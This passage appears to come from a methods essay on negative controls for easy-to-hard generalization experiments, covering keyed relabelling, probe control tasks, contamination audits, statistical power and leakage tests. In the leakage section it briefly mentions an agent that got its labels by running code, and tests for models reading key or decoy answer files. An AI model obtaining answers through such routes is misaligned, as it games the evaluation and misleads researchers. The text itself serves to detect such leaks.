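Difficulty ratings can cause a similar problem if they depend on models' errors, as they do in Kordi and colleagues' study, so the experimenter should calculate them from the original answers. Suppose they were calculated from the new answers instead, using models that know all the science. A question would then be rated easy if its new answer happened to match the original, and hard otherwise. A model that learned from the easy set to give the original answers would score 0% on the hard set.

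If the dataset contains rewordings of a question that the experimenter doesn't know about, each version gets a different number and therefore an unrelated label. A model could benefit from these rewordings in the real experiment but not in the control, so keyed relabelling mostly detects exact copies.

The method also suits multiple-choice questions better than datasets with written solutions, such as GSM8K. A solution that ends in 42 makes no sense if the key has changed the answer to 17. Removing the solutions from only the control would make it a poor match, so the experimenter would need to remove them from the comparison run too.

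### Control tasks and their critics

Keyed relabelling closely resembles the control tasks used for probes. A probe may predict parts of speech accurately because the activations encode grammar, or because the probe has learned the task by itself. To tell these explanations apart, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave each word one fixed random tag out of 45, drawn with about the same frequencies as real parts of speech. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

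On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe (the simplest kind) scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes do about equally well on the real task, but the second can memorize far more, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't help on this task.

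Selectivity can also change which layer of a model looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was less selective on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from the probe recognising individual words more easily there.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need baselines but object to using the control task as one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best solution is a lookup table that repeats each word's tag from training and gives new words the most common tag. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorizing, although memorizing is part of knowing a language. They recommend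 using the most accurate probe available because, in terms of information, a probe that learns a task is no different from activations that encode it.

Their own baseline changes the activations but not the labels. It replaces each word's contextual representation with one that ignores the sentence, then measures how much information about the real labels is lost. For parts of speech, the language model BERT outperformed such a baseline in only five of eleven languages.

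Selectivity subtracts a probe's accuracy on random tags from its accuracy on the real task. This assumes that accuracy on random tags reflects only the probe, since no language model could have learned the tags in pretraining. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) found evidence against this assumption. The paper trained a short prefix that made GPT-2 give the tags itself, without a separate classifier, and this method scored 74.5% on the control task. When GPT-2 was given random weights, the same method scored 7.7%, barely more than the 6.6% for always choosing the most common tag. The tags were equally random both times, so pretraining must have made them easier to memorize.

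The prefix also had the lowest selectivity of the three methods compared, at 19.8 points against 24.4 and 40.8 for two ordinary probes. Yet it learned the least by itself. When the model's weights were random, the prefix scored 13.1% on real parts of speech, while the ordinary probes scored 47.9% and 38.8%.

These objections matter less for keyed relabelling because it tests the learner on new questions. Hewitt and Liang note that the highest possible score on their control task is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest, so memorization can help only with the repeated words. On new keyed questions, a lookup table scores at chance, and so does a pretrained model, however much its activations help it memorize the training set. The expected score therefore doesn't depend on the learner's memory or pretraining, as long as the split has no repeats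 and the learner stays within the compute budget.

Pimentel and colleagues' complaint that the task is artificial is harder to answer. Training on real, easy questions may mainly bring out what a model has already learned, while arbitrary labels can only be memorized. The same number of training steps could therefore change the model in quite different ways. The experimenter can at least report accuracy on the training questions in both runs, to show whether the model fitted the arbitrary labels at all.

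It would also be a mistake to subtract the control's bias from the main result. *Negative controls* warns that the two biases can differ in size and even direction. Suppose 10% of the hard test questions also occur in the training set, and the model memorizes every training answer. On the keyed control, it scores 100% on the repeated questions and 25% on the rest, for 32.5% overall, or 7.5 points above chance. In the real experiment, the model might have answered 60% of the repeated questions correctly without memorizing them, so the repeats add only 4 points. Subtracting 7.5 points would correct for almost twice the actual bias.

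### Contamination and the limits of rewording

A keyed control replaces the original answers, so it tests only the pipeline that builds, runs and grades the experiment. Detecting contamination of the real questions requires a test that keeps the real answers.

A common approach is to reword the questions. For the main audit in *CleanScore*, a language model drafted two rewordings for each of 200 published questions from GSM8K and 200 from ARC, keeping the numbers and the correct answers. A model that does better on the published wording may have seen it in training. However, the rewordings may also be slightly harder or less natural, so a gap in scores isn't enough to show that the model saw the published questions.

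The audit estimated the ordinary gap with a private control bank of 60 mathematics and 40 science questions. Each had a first version, which stood in for the published one, and two rewordings made under the same rules. Because the questions had never been public, any gap on them must come from the rewording or from chance. This is a negative control in Lipsitch and colleagues' sense, but rewording may not affect the private questions as much as it affects the published ones.

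*CleanScore* makes this doubt part of the calculation. It assumes that the two ordinary gaps differ by at most ρ, which it calls the transport radius. If the gap on the published questions lies between L and U, and the gap on the private ones between l and u, the part due to earlier exposure lies between

L − u − ρ and U − l + ρ

Suppose the published gap is between 2 and 10 points, the private gap is between −3 and 3, and ρ is 2. The effect of exposure is then between −3 and 15 points. The published gap alone seemed to show an advantage, but with the control and the allowance included, the range contains zero.

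The data can't determine ρ, so the audit fixed a range of values beforehand and reported results for each. Choosing too small a value can make the intervals unreliable. In a simulation with a true mismatch of 5 points, intervals that assumed no mismatch contained the right answer only 44.5% of the time. Assuming 2.5 points raised this to 93.1%, and assuming 5 points raised it to nearly 100%, but the intervals grew from about 9.5 points wide to 19.5.

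None of the five open models in the audit (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) showed an advantage that met the criteria. This is weak evidence that they had no advantage, because in simulations with a real advantage of ten points, the same criteria detected it in only 5% of audits on GSM8K and 11% on ARC. The low detection rates are partly due to the small control bank. With 800 published and 200 private questions, the rate on GSM8K would be 58%.

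The more important result comes from models the researchers contaminated on purpose. They fine-tuned four small models from different developers on 1,000 records, including the published wording of 100 GSM8K questions from the audit. They held out the other 100 questions to measure how much fine-tuning changed accuracy in general. They repeated the fine-tuning four times for each model, with different random seeds.

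The leaked questions gained 25.2 points over the held-out questions on the published wording and 19.2 points on rewordings the models had never seen. A test that compares the two wordings would find only the 6-point difference and miss the other 76% of the effect (95% interval 50% to 113%). A figure above 100% means that the rewordings gained more than the published wording. StableLM-2-1.6B, for example, gained 18.0 points on the published questions and 21.3 on the rewordings, so an audit would have found a gap in the wrong direction.

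Leaving the answer options unchanged can hide even more of a leak's effect. The audit's ARC rewordings changed the question but kept the options, so a model could still recognise the correct option's text. In one experiment, leaking the questions and correct answers raised StableLM's accuracy by 49 points on the published questions and by 51 on the rewordings. Rewording the options as well reduced the gain to about 20 points. As a negative control, the researchers ran the same fine-tuning without leaked questions and found differences of at most 2 points.

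The size of the effect outside these experiments is uncertain. The leak was deliberate and concentrated, all the models had fewer than two billion parameters, and the gain on unseen rewordings of GSM8K ranged from 4 to 36 points. In its first run, OLMo-2-1B lost 34 points on the questions that weren't leaked, so much of its apparent gain came from avoiding that loss on the leaked questions. Still, getting the same score after rewording the hard questions in an easy-to-hard experiment doesn't show that the model is free of contamination. Entirely new questions would be a stronger test, but they may differ in difficulty, which the comparison would have to allow for separately.

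The same kind of allowance, ρ, is useful for a keyed control. Suppose easy training raises accuracy on the real hard questions by 12 points, with an interval from 9 to 15, and on the keyed ones by 1 point, with an interval from −1.5 to 3.5. The part of the real gain that isn't due to bias is at least 9 − 3.5 − ρ, or 5.5 − ρ. This lower bound is above zero unless the biases in the two experiments differ by 5.5 points or more. In the example with repeated questions, they differed by 3.5 points. Contamination that easy training helps bring out would count towards ρ in full, because the keyed control has none of it.

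### Giving the model the key

The guidance paper notes that negative controls are sometimes poor at detecting errors that pull a result towards zero, and that positive controls may work better for these. Keyed relabelling could be paired with a positive control that uses the same questions, format and grader but gives the model the key, so the model should succeed.

*Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes a similar pair of controls in a search for drugs that stop bacteria from forming protective films. The researchers left some wells of each test plate untreated, expecting no inhibition, and put a known antibiotic in others, expecting complete inhibition. If either control gives the wrong result, that plate's results for the new drugs may be unreliable.

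Few models can compute AES without running code, so the form in which they get the key matters. A model with a code tool can be given the key, the question's number and a description of the relabelling steps. For a model without tools, the prompt can include the result of the encryption, for instance by stating that the code for this question is 2 and that the correct option is the one with that number in alphabetical order. Accuracy should then be close to 100%.

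A score near chance in the main control means little unless a model given the key scores near 100% under the same grader. If the grader can't read 40% of the replies and marks them wrong, a model that guesses will score 15% instead of 25%. If a leak raises the model's true accuracy to 35%, it will score 21%, and the experimenter may conclude that there is no leak. The arm with the key would reveal the fault by scoring only about 60%.

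The experimenter should fix the required score in advance, as a failed experiment in *CleanScore* shows. In the first attempt to contaminate StableLM on ARC, the training records ended with the letter of the correct option, but the grader compared the probabilities of the options' texts and showed the model no letters. The model learned to favour whichever option came first in the original list. Its accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points, although the training loss looked normal. The plan had required a gain of at least 5 points over the other questions, so the researchers rejected the run. The leak of 49 points came from a second attempt, in which the records contained the text of the answer.

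Revealing the code for only some questions would show how small a leak the experiment can detect. If the model is given the code for one question in ten and guesses on the rest, its expected score is 32.5%, the same as if 10% of the questions were repeated. These runs should use a separate copy of the model and a different key, so that nothing from them can reach the main control.

If the model succeeds when the prompt includes the key, the questions are answerable and the grader accepts correct answers. This doesn't show that fine-tuning can teach the model anything, because the prompt already contains all the information the model needs. Testing whether fine-tuning can teach the model requires a learnable rule, such as "the longest option is correct".

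## Scoring a result that should be at chance

A model that has learned nothing useful can still score above nominal chance on a negative control. The baseline may be too low, the grader may accept wrong answers, or the experimenter may report the best of several runs. Even without these problems, the score will fall slightly above or below chance. The experimenter needs to know the expected score from guessing and how much the score varies when the whole experiment is repeated with different keys.

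### What a guess is worth

Suppose the task in a factoring control is to give the last digit of the smaller prime factor. A large prime can only end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, since any other ending makes it divisible by 2 or 5. Guessing among these four digits therefore scores 25%, rather than the 10% expected from guessing among all ten. If the grader accepts the last digit of either factor, guessing can score 50%. For example, when the product ends in 1, the factors end in 1 and 1, 3 and 7, 7 and 3, or 9 and 9, all about equally often, so "3" is right half the time.

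When labels are unbalanced, as on StrategyQA, the baseline rises to the score for always giving the most common answer. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) notes that guessing evenly among m options is right 1/m of the time, however common each label is, so an untrained model may start below this baseline. If training on easy examples then teaches the model only which answer is more common, its score rises to the baseline, which looks like easy-to-hard generalization.

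Partial credit can change the baseline even more. If a question asks for eight bits of an AES encryption, a guess gets all eight right once in 256 attempts, or 0.4% of the time, but with credit for each correct bit it earns 50% on average. Partial credit also changes the error bars. The standard error, the typical size of the random error in a score, is √(p(1−p)/n) for n independent questions that each score 0 or 1. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that this formula tends to give error bars that are too wide for fractional scores. In the eight-bit example, they would be 2.8 times too wide.

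A lenient grader might search the reply for the correct letter and accept "either B or C" whenever the answer is B or C. A model that always names two of four options then scores 50%. Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If a question counts as solved when any of k independent guesses is right, the expected score is

1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵏ

With four options and eight random guesses, the chance that at least one guess is correct is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%. A model that gives the same answer all eight times scores 25%, so training that only makes a model's answers more varied can raise its score by up to 65 points. Taking a majority vote over the eight answers avoids this, because only one answer is scored.

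A program that ignores the questions is a useful test of the grader. The program can submit random answers, one constant answer, and replies that name several options. If any of these beats the baseline, the baseline is wrong.

### Why the SGR breaks down

Suppose a model scores 25.1% on a four-option control before training, 25.6% after easy training and 25.3% after hard training. The SGR divides the gain from easy training by the gain from hard training, so here it is 0.5/0.2, or 250%. If the hard-trained model had scored 25.0%, the SGR would have been −500%. With 1,200 questions, each score has a standard error of 1.25 points, and all three are within half a standard error of chance.

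If three scores vary independently around the same value and by the same amount, their six possible orders are equally likely. The SGR exceeds 100% in the two orders that put the hard-trained score in the middle and is negative in the two that put the untrained score there, so each outcome happens a third of the time. The ratio follows a Cauchy distribution centred on 50%, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, so the average SGR doesn't converge as runs are added. About 43% of such experiments would have an SGR above 70%, the bottom of the range that Hase and colleagues usually found on real questions.

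The experimenter should instead report the raw differences, here +0.5 and +0.2 points, with their standard errors. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question when they answer the same questions. On a keyed control no question is easier than another, so this reduces the standard error only because questions on which the models give the same answer cancel out. With two options, the standard error of the difference is √(d/n), where d is the share of questions on which the models disagree and n is the number of questions. If two models disagree on 10% of 1,200 questions, the standard error is 0.9 points, compared with 2.0 if one treats their scores as independent.

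### How many questions a small effect requires

To detect a true accuracy of 51% on two-option questions, an experimenter has to choose two error rates. A one-sided 5% test gives a false positive in 5% of experiments where the model is guessing. A test with 80% power misses the effect in 20% of experiments where it exists.

For n questions, a guesser's score has a standard error of 0.5/√n. To keep false alarms at 5%, the experimenter sets the threshold 1.645 standard errors above chance:

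0.5 + 1.645 × 0.5/√n

If the true accuracy is 51%, the score exceeds the threshold 80% of the time when the threshold is 0.842 standard errors below 0.51. Setting the two expressions equal gives

0.01 × √n = (1.645 + 0.842) × 0.5

so √n is about 124.3 and n is about 15,500. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of questions:

| True accuracy, two options | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 620 |
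| 52% | 3,900 |
| 51.4% | 7,900 |
| 51% | 15,500 |

Gohr's network scored 51.4% on eight rounds of Speck. With 1,200 questions, the test would detect a true accuracy of 51% only 17% of the time. Miller suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions, but that figure comes from an example in which two models differ by three points.

Scoring the probability that a model gives to the correct option, instead of its chosen answer, can reduce the noise. In one of Miller's examples, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for answers scored as right or wrong. The same precision therefore takes a third as many questions. The control should use this method only if the main experiment does.

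The calculation also assumes that the questions' labels are independent. If each question appears in three wordings with the same label, and the model answers all three alike, 15,500 questions provide only as much information as about 5,200 independent ones. Miller found a case like this in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for shared passages made the standard error three times larger. Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

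### The best of many checkpoints

Training usually produces several checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages), and researchers often report the best one. A model that guesses on 400 two-option questions scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so if 20 checkpoints guess independently, the best should score about 54.7%.

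Yauney and Mimno use this expected maximum as a stronger baseline and give the maximum's exact distribution. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k questions right, the probability that the best of t independent guessers does so is F(k)ᵗ. For example, a checkpoint that gets 218 of 400 questions right scores 54.5%. A single guesser does at least that well only 4% of the time, but the best of 20 does so 56% of the time.

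One study tested six language models of about seven billion parameters on 16 tasks, choosing the best of up to 200 prompts for each task. The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 of 288 experiments. In 56 of those 255, it did no better than a stricter baseline, the expected best score among the same number of random guessers.

Selection also affects public rankings. Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, let some companies test several models privately and publish only the best score. In simulations for *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points on the site's scale.

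Checkpoints from one training run usually resemble one another, so 20 of them give fewer than 20 independent chances and the formula corrects too much. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of questions and scoring it on another is cleaner, for both the main experiment and the control. With pseudorandom labels, success on the first set doesn't help predict success on the second, so the expected score returns to 50%.

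### Why keys and training runs count, not questions

*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Retraining adds another source of variation. In a two-option control where 60% of questions have the same answer, one training run may produce a model that always gives the common answer, and another may produce one that always gives the rare answer. These models would score 60% and 40%, each about seven standard errors from 50% on 1,200 questions, although neither has learned anything about the questions themselves.

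Repeating the training with the same key doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a pretrained model knows the original answers to 1,200 two-option questions and keeps giving them after training on keyed labels. About one key in twelve will agree with the original answers on at least 52% of the questions by chance. With such a key, 20 training runs would all score 52% or more, and an experimenter who treated the results as 24,000 independent answers would find them more than six standard errors above chance.

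A new key would remove the coincidence, so each replication should use a new key and a new training run, followed by the same selection and grading as in the main experiment. The standard error comes from the spread of the final scores across replications. Adding questions makes each score more precise but can't reduce the variation between training runs.

These scores form an empirical null distribution, the range of results the experiment produces when there is no effect. This distribution also provides a rough test of the real result. If the real gain came from the same distribution as 19 keyed gains, it would be equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it would be the largest 5% of the time. A 5% test by rank therefore needs at least 19 keys, and a 1% test needs at least 99.

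Using more keys also gives a more precise estimate of the spread. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five keys, and 0.8 to 1.5 times the estimate with 20. Twenty replications are practical when each fits 160 examples, but may not be when each trains a large model from scratch.

### How epidemiologists calibrate p-values

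A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect. The usual calculation allows for random error but assumes that the study has no bias. *Interpreting observational studies* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2014) tested that assumption by applying three drug-safety study designs to drugs that shouldn't cause the harm in question. A test at the 5% level should give a significant result for about one such drug in 20. One design gave significant results for 17 of 34 drugs, and the other two each gave them for 33 of 46.

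They then fitted a normal distribution to the biases of these negative controls, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a new estimate y with standard error τ, calibration replaces the usual y/τ with

z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + τ²)

A larger study reduces τ but not σ, so adding more patients can't make a badly biased design convincing. The researchers tested each drug against a distribution built from the others, and after this calibration the numbers of significant controls fell to 2, 5 and 3.

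One design linked the antidepressant sertraline to bleeding in the upper digestive tract, with an odds ratio of 2.2 and a p-value below 0.001. The control drugs, which aren't thought to cause bleeding, had a mean log odds ratio of 0.90, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.5. Sertraline therefore looked no worse than the controls, and its calibrated p-value was 0.71. The link between the tuberculosis drug isoniazid and liver injury, with an odds ratio of 4.0, remained significant after calibration, with a p-value of 0.01.

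Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen challenged the method in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016). The method assumes that the bias in the main result comes from the same normal distribution as the biases in the controls. They found that false alarms can exceed the intended rate when this assumption fails badly, and that calibration can miss many more real effects. They called routine calibration premature and preferred to report random and systematic error separately.

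In *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues replied that the critics' simulation was unrealistic because its controls all had a strong bias of nearly the same size, whereas the biases of real controls vary widely. They accepted that calibration misses more real effects but attributed this to biased designs. They also acknowledged that testing controls against one another doesn't show that the method works for a drug outside the set.

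Later simulations suggest that the choice of controls matters a lot. Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, studied a version of the method that calibrates confidence intervals. Calibration worked best against unmeasured confounding (a hidden cause that affects both treatment and outcome), and it brought only small improvements when the controls were unsuitable.

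The critics' objection is stronger for a keyed control than for drug studies. The keys share their questions and code, so their biases should be similar, a situation Schuemie and colleagues considered unrealistic for drugs. They also warn that a completely random variable, such as the last digit of a person's zip code in a nutrition study, makes a poor negative control because its bias will be zero. A task made of random bit strings has much the same defect. Even keyed relabelling leaves out some of the main experiment's biases, so a p-value calibrated with keyed scores alone would make the main result look more certain than it is.

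### How often a false hypothesis produces a hit

*Phantom Evidence* suggests another way to use the replications. A hit is any result that the researcher would count as a success, such as a score that passes the 5% test. The strength of the evidence from a hit is the likelihood ratio

Pr(hit if the hypothesis is true) / Pr(hit if the hypothesis is false)

Here, the effective number of options is one divided by the lower probability. The upper probability can't exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed this number.

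A single test at the 5% level gives 20 effective options. If a real effect produces a hit 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 18, and someone who began with even odds should end up 95% confident. If the researcher instead tests 20 independent checkpoints and reports any success, guessing produces at least one hit with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, which leaves 1.6 effective options. Even if a real effect always produced a hit, the same person would reach only 61% confidence.

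The control can measure this only if it includes the whole procedure. A control that tests only one checkpoint would still suggest 20 options, because it omits the selection. Including the whole procedure also avoids having to count the independent analyses. *Phantom Evidence* acknowledges that this count has no unique answer when researchers could have analysed the data in many ways.

The measured number is uncertain. If none of 20 keys produces a hit, the 95% upper limit on the true hit rate is still 14%, so the experimenter can claim only about seven effective options.

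Several hits from the same system also count for less than they seem to. In a simple model from *Phantom Evidence*, n results with correlation r between every pair carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent results. With a correlation of 0.1, ten datasets are worth about five, and no number of datasets is worth more than ten.

### An upper limit on the residual gain

"Not significantly above chance" is a weak conclusion because a small enough experiment will nearly always produce it. Suppose a model gets 612 of 1,200 two-option questions right, or 51%. The p-value is 0.24, but the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is 53.4%. The data therefore don't rule out a residual gain (the model's true advantage over chance on the control) of 3.4 points.

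The experimenter should report this upper limit and compare it with a margin chosen beforehand. *Negative controls and how to use them* likewise recommends defining a null result in advance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets its equivalence bounds (the limits within which a difference counts as negligible) before testing. It also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero.

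With several keys, the calculation uses the mean and spread of their scores. Suppose 20 keys score an average of 0.3 points above chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error is 1.5/√20, or 0.34. For 20 values, the one-sided 95% multiplier is 1.73, so the upper limit is 0.3 + 1.73 × 0.34, or about 0.9 points, which is within a margin of one point.

The margin should depend on the size of the real effect. A residual gain of one point matters little if easy training improved the real score by 12 points, but it could explain half of a two-point improvement. If the true residual gain is zero and the standard deviation is 1.5 points, about 16 keys give an 80% chance of getting the upper limit below one point. A margin of half a point needs nearly four times as many keys.

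A score well below chance also needs attention, because the labels may be reversed or the grader may be rejecting valid answers. The experimenter can check both directions by requiring the two-sided 90% interval to lie within the margin on either side of chance. In the example with 20 keys, the interval runs from −0.3 to 0.9 points and passes. An interval from −0.5 to 1.8 would include both zero and gains larger than the margin, so the experimenter would need more keys before drawing a conclusion.

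## When the control succeeds because of leakage

Suppose a four-option control averages 35% over 20 fresh keys, and the experimenter has already checked the baseline and the grader. Either information about the labels is leaking to the model, or the model has found a weakness in the cipher. Leakage is much more likely and much easier to test for, so the experimenter should rule it out first.

The score gives an idea of the leak's size. A model that knows the labels of a share f of the questions and guesses on the rest has an expected score of

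0.25 + 0.75f

A score of 35% therefore means that f is about 13%. If a search finds that 10% of the test questions also occur in the training set, these repeats can explain at most 7.5 of the 10 points above chance, so there is probably another leak.

### Routes and tests

The table pairs five likely routes with a test for each.

| Route | Test | Result if this is the leak |
|---|---|---|
| The key comes from a reused random seed | Draw new keys with a secure generator on a separate machine | The score falls to chance |
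| The model's tools can reach the key or the answers | Remove the access and rerun | The score falls to chance |
| Questions occur in both the training and test sets | Search for duplicates and score them separately | Only the repeated questions score above chance |
| Formatting or item order hints at the label | Train a classifier on the metadata alone | The classifier also beats chance |
| The experimenter tuned the method on test scores | Lock the plan, draw a new key and run once | The new run scores at chance |

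Scripts often fix the random seed, for example at 42, to make runs exactly repeatable. If the key comes from the same generator, anyone who guesses the seed can regenerate the key. Choosing an unusual seed helps little, because a 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values. If each takes a thousand operations to try, a processor core that performs two billion operations per second can try them all in 36 minutes. About 40 binary labels are enough to identify the correct seed.

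Drawing the key on a separate machine stops the model from working it out from a predictable seed, but it also stops the model from reading the key file with its tools, so a drop in the score wouldn't show which leak was responsible. To find out, the experimenter can first draw a secure key and store it where the old one was. If the score falls to chance, the seed was the leak. If the score falls only once the key is on another machine, the model was probably reading the file.

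A decoy gives more direct evidence. The experimenter replaces the real answer file with one made with a different key. A model that copies from the decoy will match nearly all of the decoy's answers, while a model that ignores it will match about 25%. The experimenter should also remove any program that can compute the labels, since one of Anthropic's agents got its labels by running code.

Even a careful split can leave duplicates in both the training and test data. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes a software package that looks for leakage in biomedical machine learning. One example combined gene-expression data from 14 ovarian cancer studies and held out one study at a time for testing. A similarity search still found 21,435 pairs of nearly identical samples on opposite sides of a split, possibly because some patients appeared in more than one study.

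A metadata classifier is trained on everything except the content of the question, such as prompt length, position in the file and stray spaces around the options. It should use all these features together, because a scan of one feature at a time can miss a leak. In the cancer example, Korkmaz deliberately added a noisy copy of the outcome to the data. The copy scored 0.54 in a single-feature scan, well below the 0.9 needed to flag it. A test of all the features together did detect a problem, with a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.27 for the clean data.

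Tuning on test scores is easy to miss when software runs the experiments. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two systems that do machine-learning research without human help, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each has a step that picks the most promising of several experiments. The researchers gave this step five finished experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They then reversed the order of the test results alone, so the worst experiment in training and validation had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 had never picked that experiment before the reversal, but picked it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

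### Training with random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) reports the closest precedent for a control that succeeds unexpectedly. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. With random rewards, one would expect these changes to cancel out on average.

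#### Contamination

*Reasoning or Memorization?* traces the gain to contamination. The researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly, despite seeing only part of each question. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, whose problems are newer than the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly.

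They then built a test that the model couldn't have memorized. RandomCalculation consists of randomly generated arithmetic with 1 to 20 steps, using whole numbers from 0 to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. One five-step problem is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81²

The squares add up to 8,586, and the middle part raises the result only to about 8,586.0004. A model would almost never get every decimal right, so the correct reward gave partial credit based on the size of the error. An answer of 8,586 would earn about 0.9998.

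With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small gains, which faded as the problems went from five steps to ten. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. These results support the contamination account, but the model's exposure to the problems isn't the only difference in the comparison. Long arithmetic requires different skills from competition mathematics, and the partial credit gives more information than a right-or-wrong check.

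In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorization inside Qwen. They measured the model's perplexity while training it on rewards for incorrect answers. Perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the questions and answers taken together. In Llama, it rose on both. They also copied internal activations from the trained Qwen model into the original one, layer by layer, and located the retrieval of answers in layers 18 to 20. Adjusting certain neurons there strengthened or weakened the effect. However, they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include any question the model had learned to solve properly.

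#### A baseline that was too low

Part of the gain may be measurement error. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several such studies, including the one by Shao and colleagues, underestimated how well the models did before training. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the experiment, gives the disputed starting accuracy as 49.4% and the higher estimate as 64.3%. If the final scores are right, the higher baseline reduces the gain to 6.5 points for random rewards and 14.2 for correct rewards.

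*Reasoning or Memorization?* identifies unfamiliarity with the chat template, the fixed layout that surrounds each prompt, as a likely cause. The base model had never seen the template, and its accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers used one. Much of the later gain only restored the accuracy it had without the template. A keyed control limits this problem because learning the format can raise a score to chance but not above it.

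#### Clipping

In the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a part of the training algorithm that limits how far a word's probability can move in one update. With a typical limit of 20%, a word at 50% can move between 40% and 60%. When random rewards carry it outside this range, clipping on average pushes it back. For a word at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push it up. Random rewards would therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen's tendency to reason in computer code. *Reasoning or Memorization?* accepts the mechanism but argues that it brings out memorized answers instead.

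Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derive limits on the size of this bias and conclude that it is too small to teach the model anything useful. Clipping makes a model's answers less varied, but they find that this doesn't reliably improve accuracy. They also report gains for Llama models and for QwQ, another reasoning model, and so reject the view that only contaminated Qwen models benefit. They attribute the gains to the model's strength, because a strong model writes few wrong answers and random rewards therefore seldom reinforce a mistake.

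#### Prior skill and elicitation

Prior skill also matters in *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses Operation, a set of puzzles that define new mathematical symbols. Qwen2.5-7B completed none of the truncated puzzles word for word, yet random rewards raised its accuracy from 27.2% to 53.6%. Correct rewards raised it to 82.4%. On puzzles where the models were weak from the start, random rewards mostly had no effect or lowered their accuracy.

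Wu and colleagues measure skill by how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. One exception to the pattern is SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that they count as a weak task, where random rewards raised Qwen's score from 1.5% to 10.2%. The completion test detects only word-for-word memory, so it can't rule out exposure to similar puzzles. Still, contamination with the test questions is a poor explanation for the 26-point gain on Operation.

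In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) go further by using newly generated arithmetic word problems. They trained copies of OLMo-2, an open model, saved at different stages of its development. A copy from the end of general pretraining started at 2.5% and gained 4.3 points on average from random rewards, compared with 79.5 from correct ones. A copy saved slightly later, after its developers began adding more specialised data, started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points from random rewards.

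The runs behind that average varied widely. Four of the eight ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and they account for most of the gain. Across the twelve copies from the later stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10, so someone who ran the experiment once could have found anything from a loss to a large gain.

Mao and colleagues also trained both copies on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later copy had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier copy gained 2.9. The number of accidentally rewarded mistakes was the same for both, so Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for the difference.

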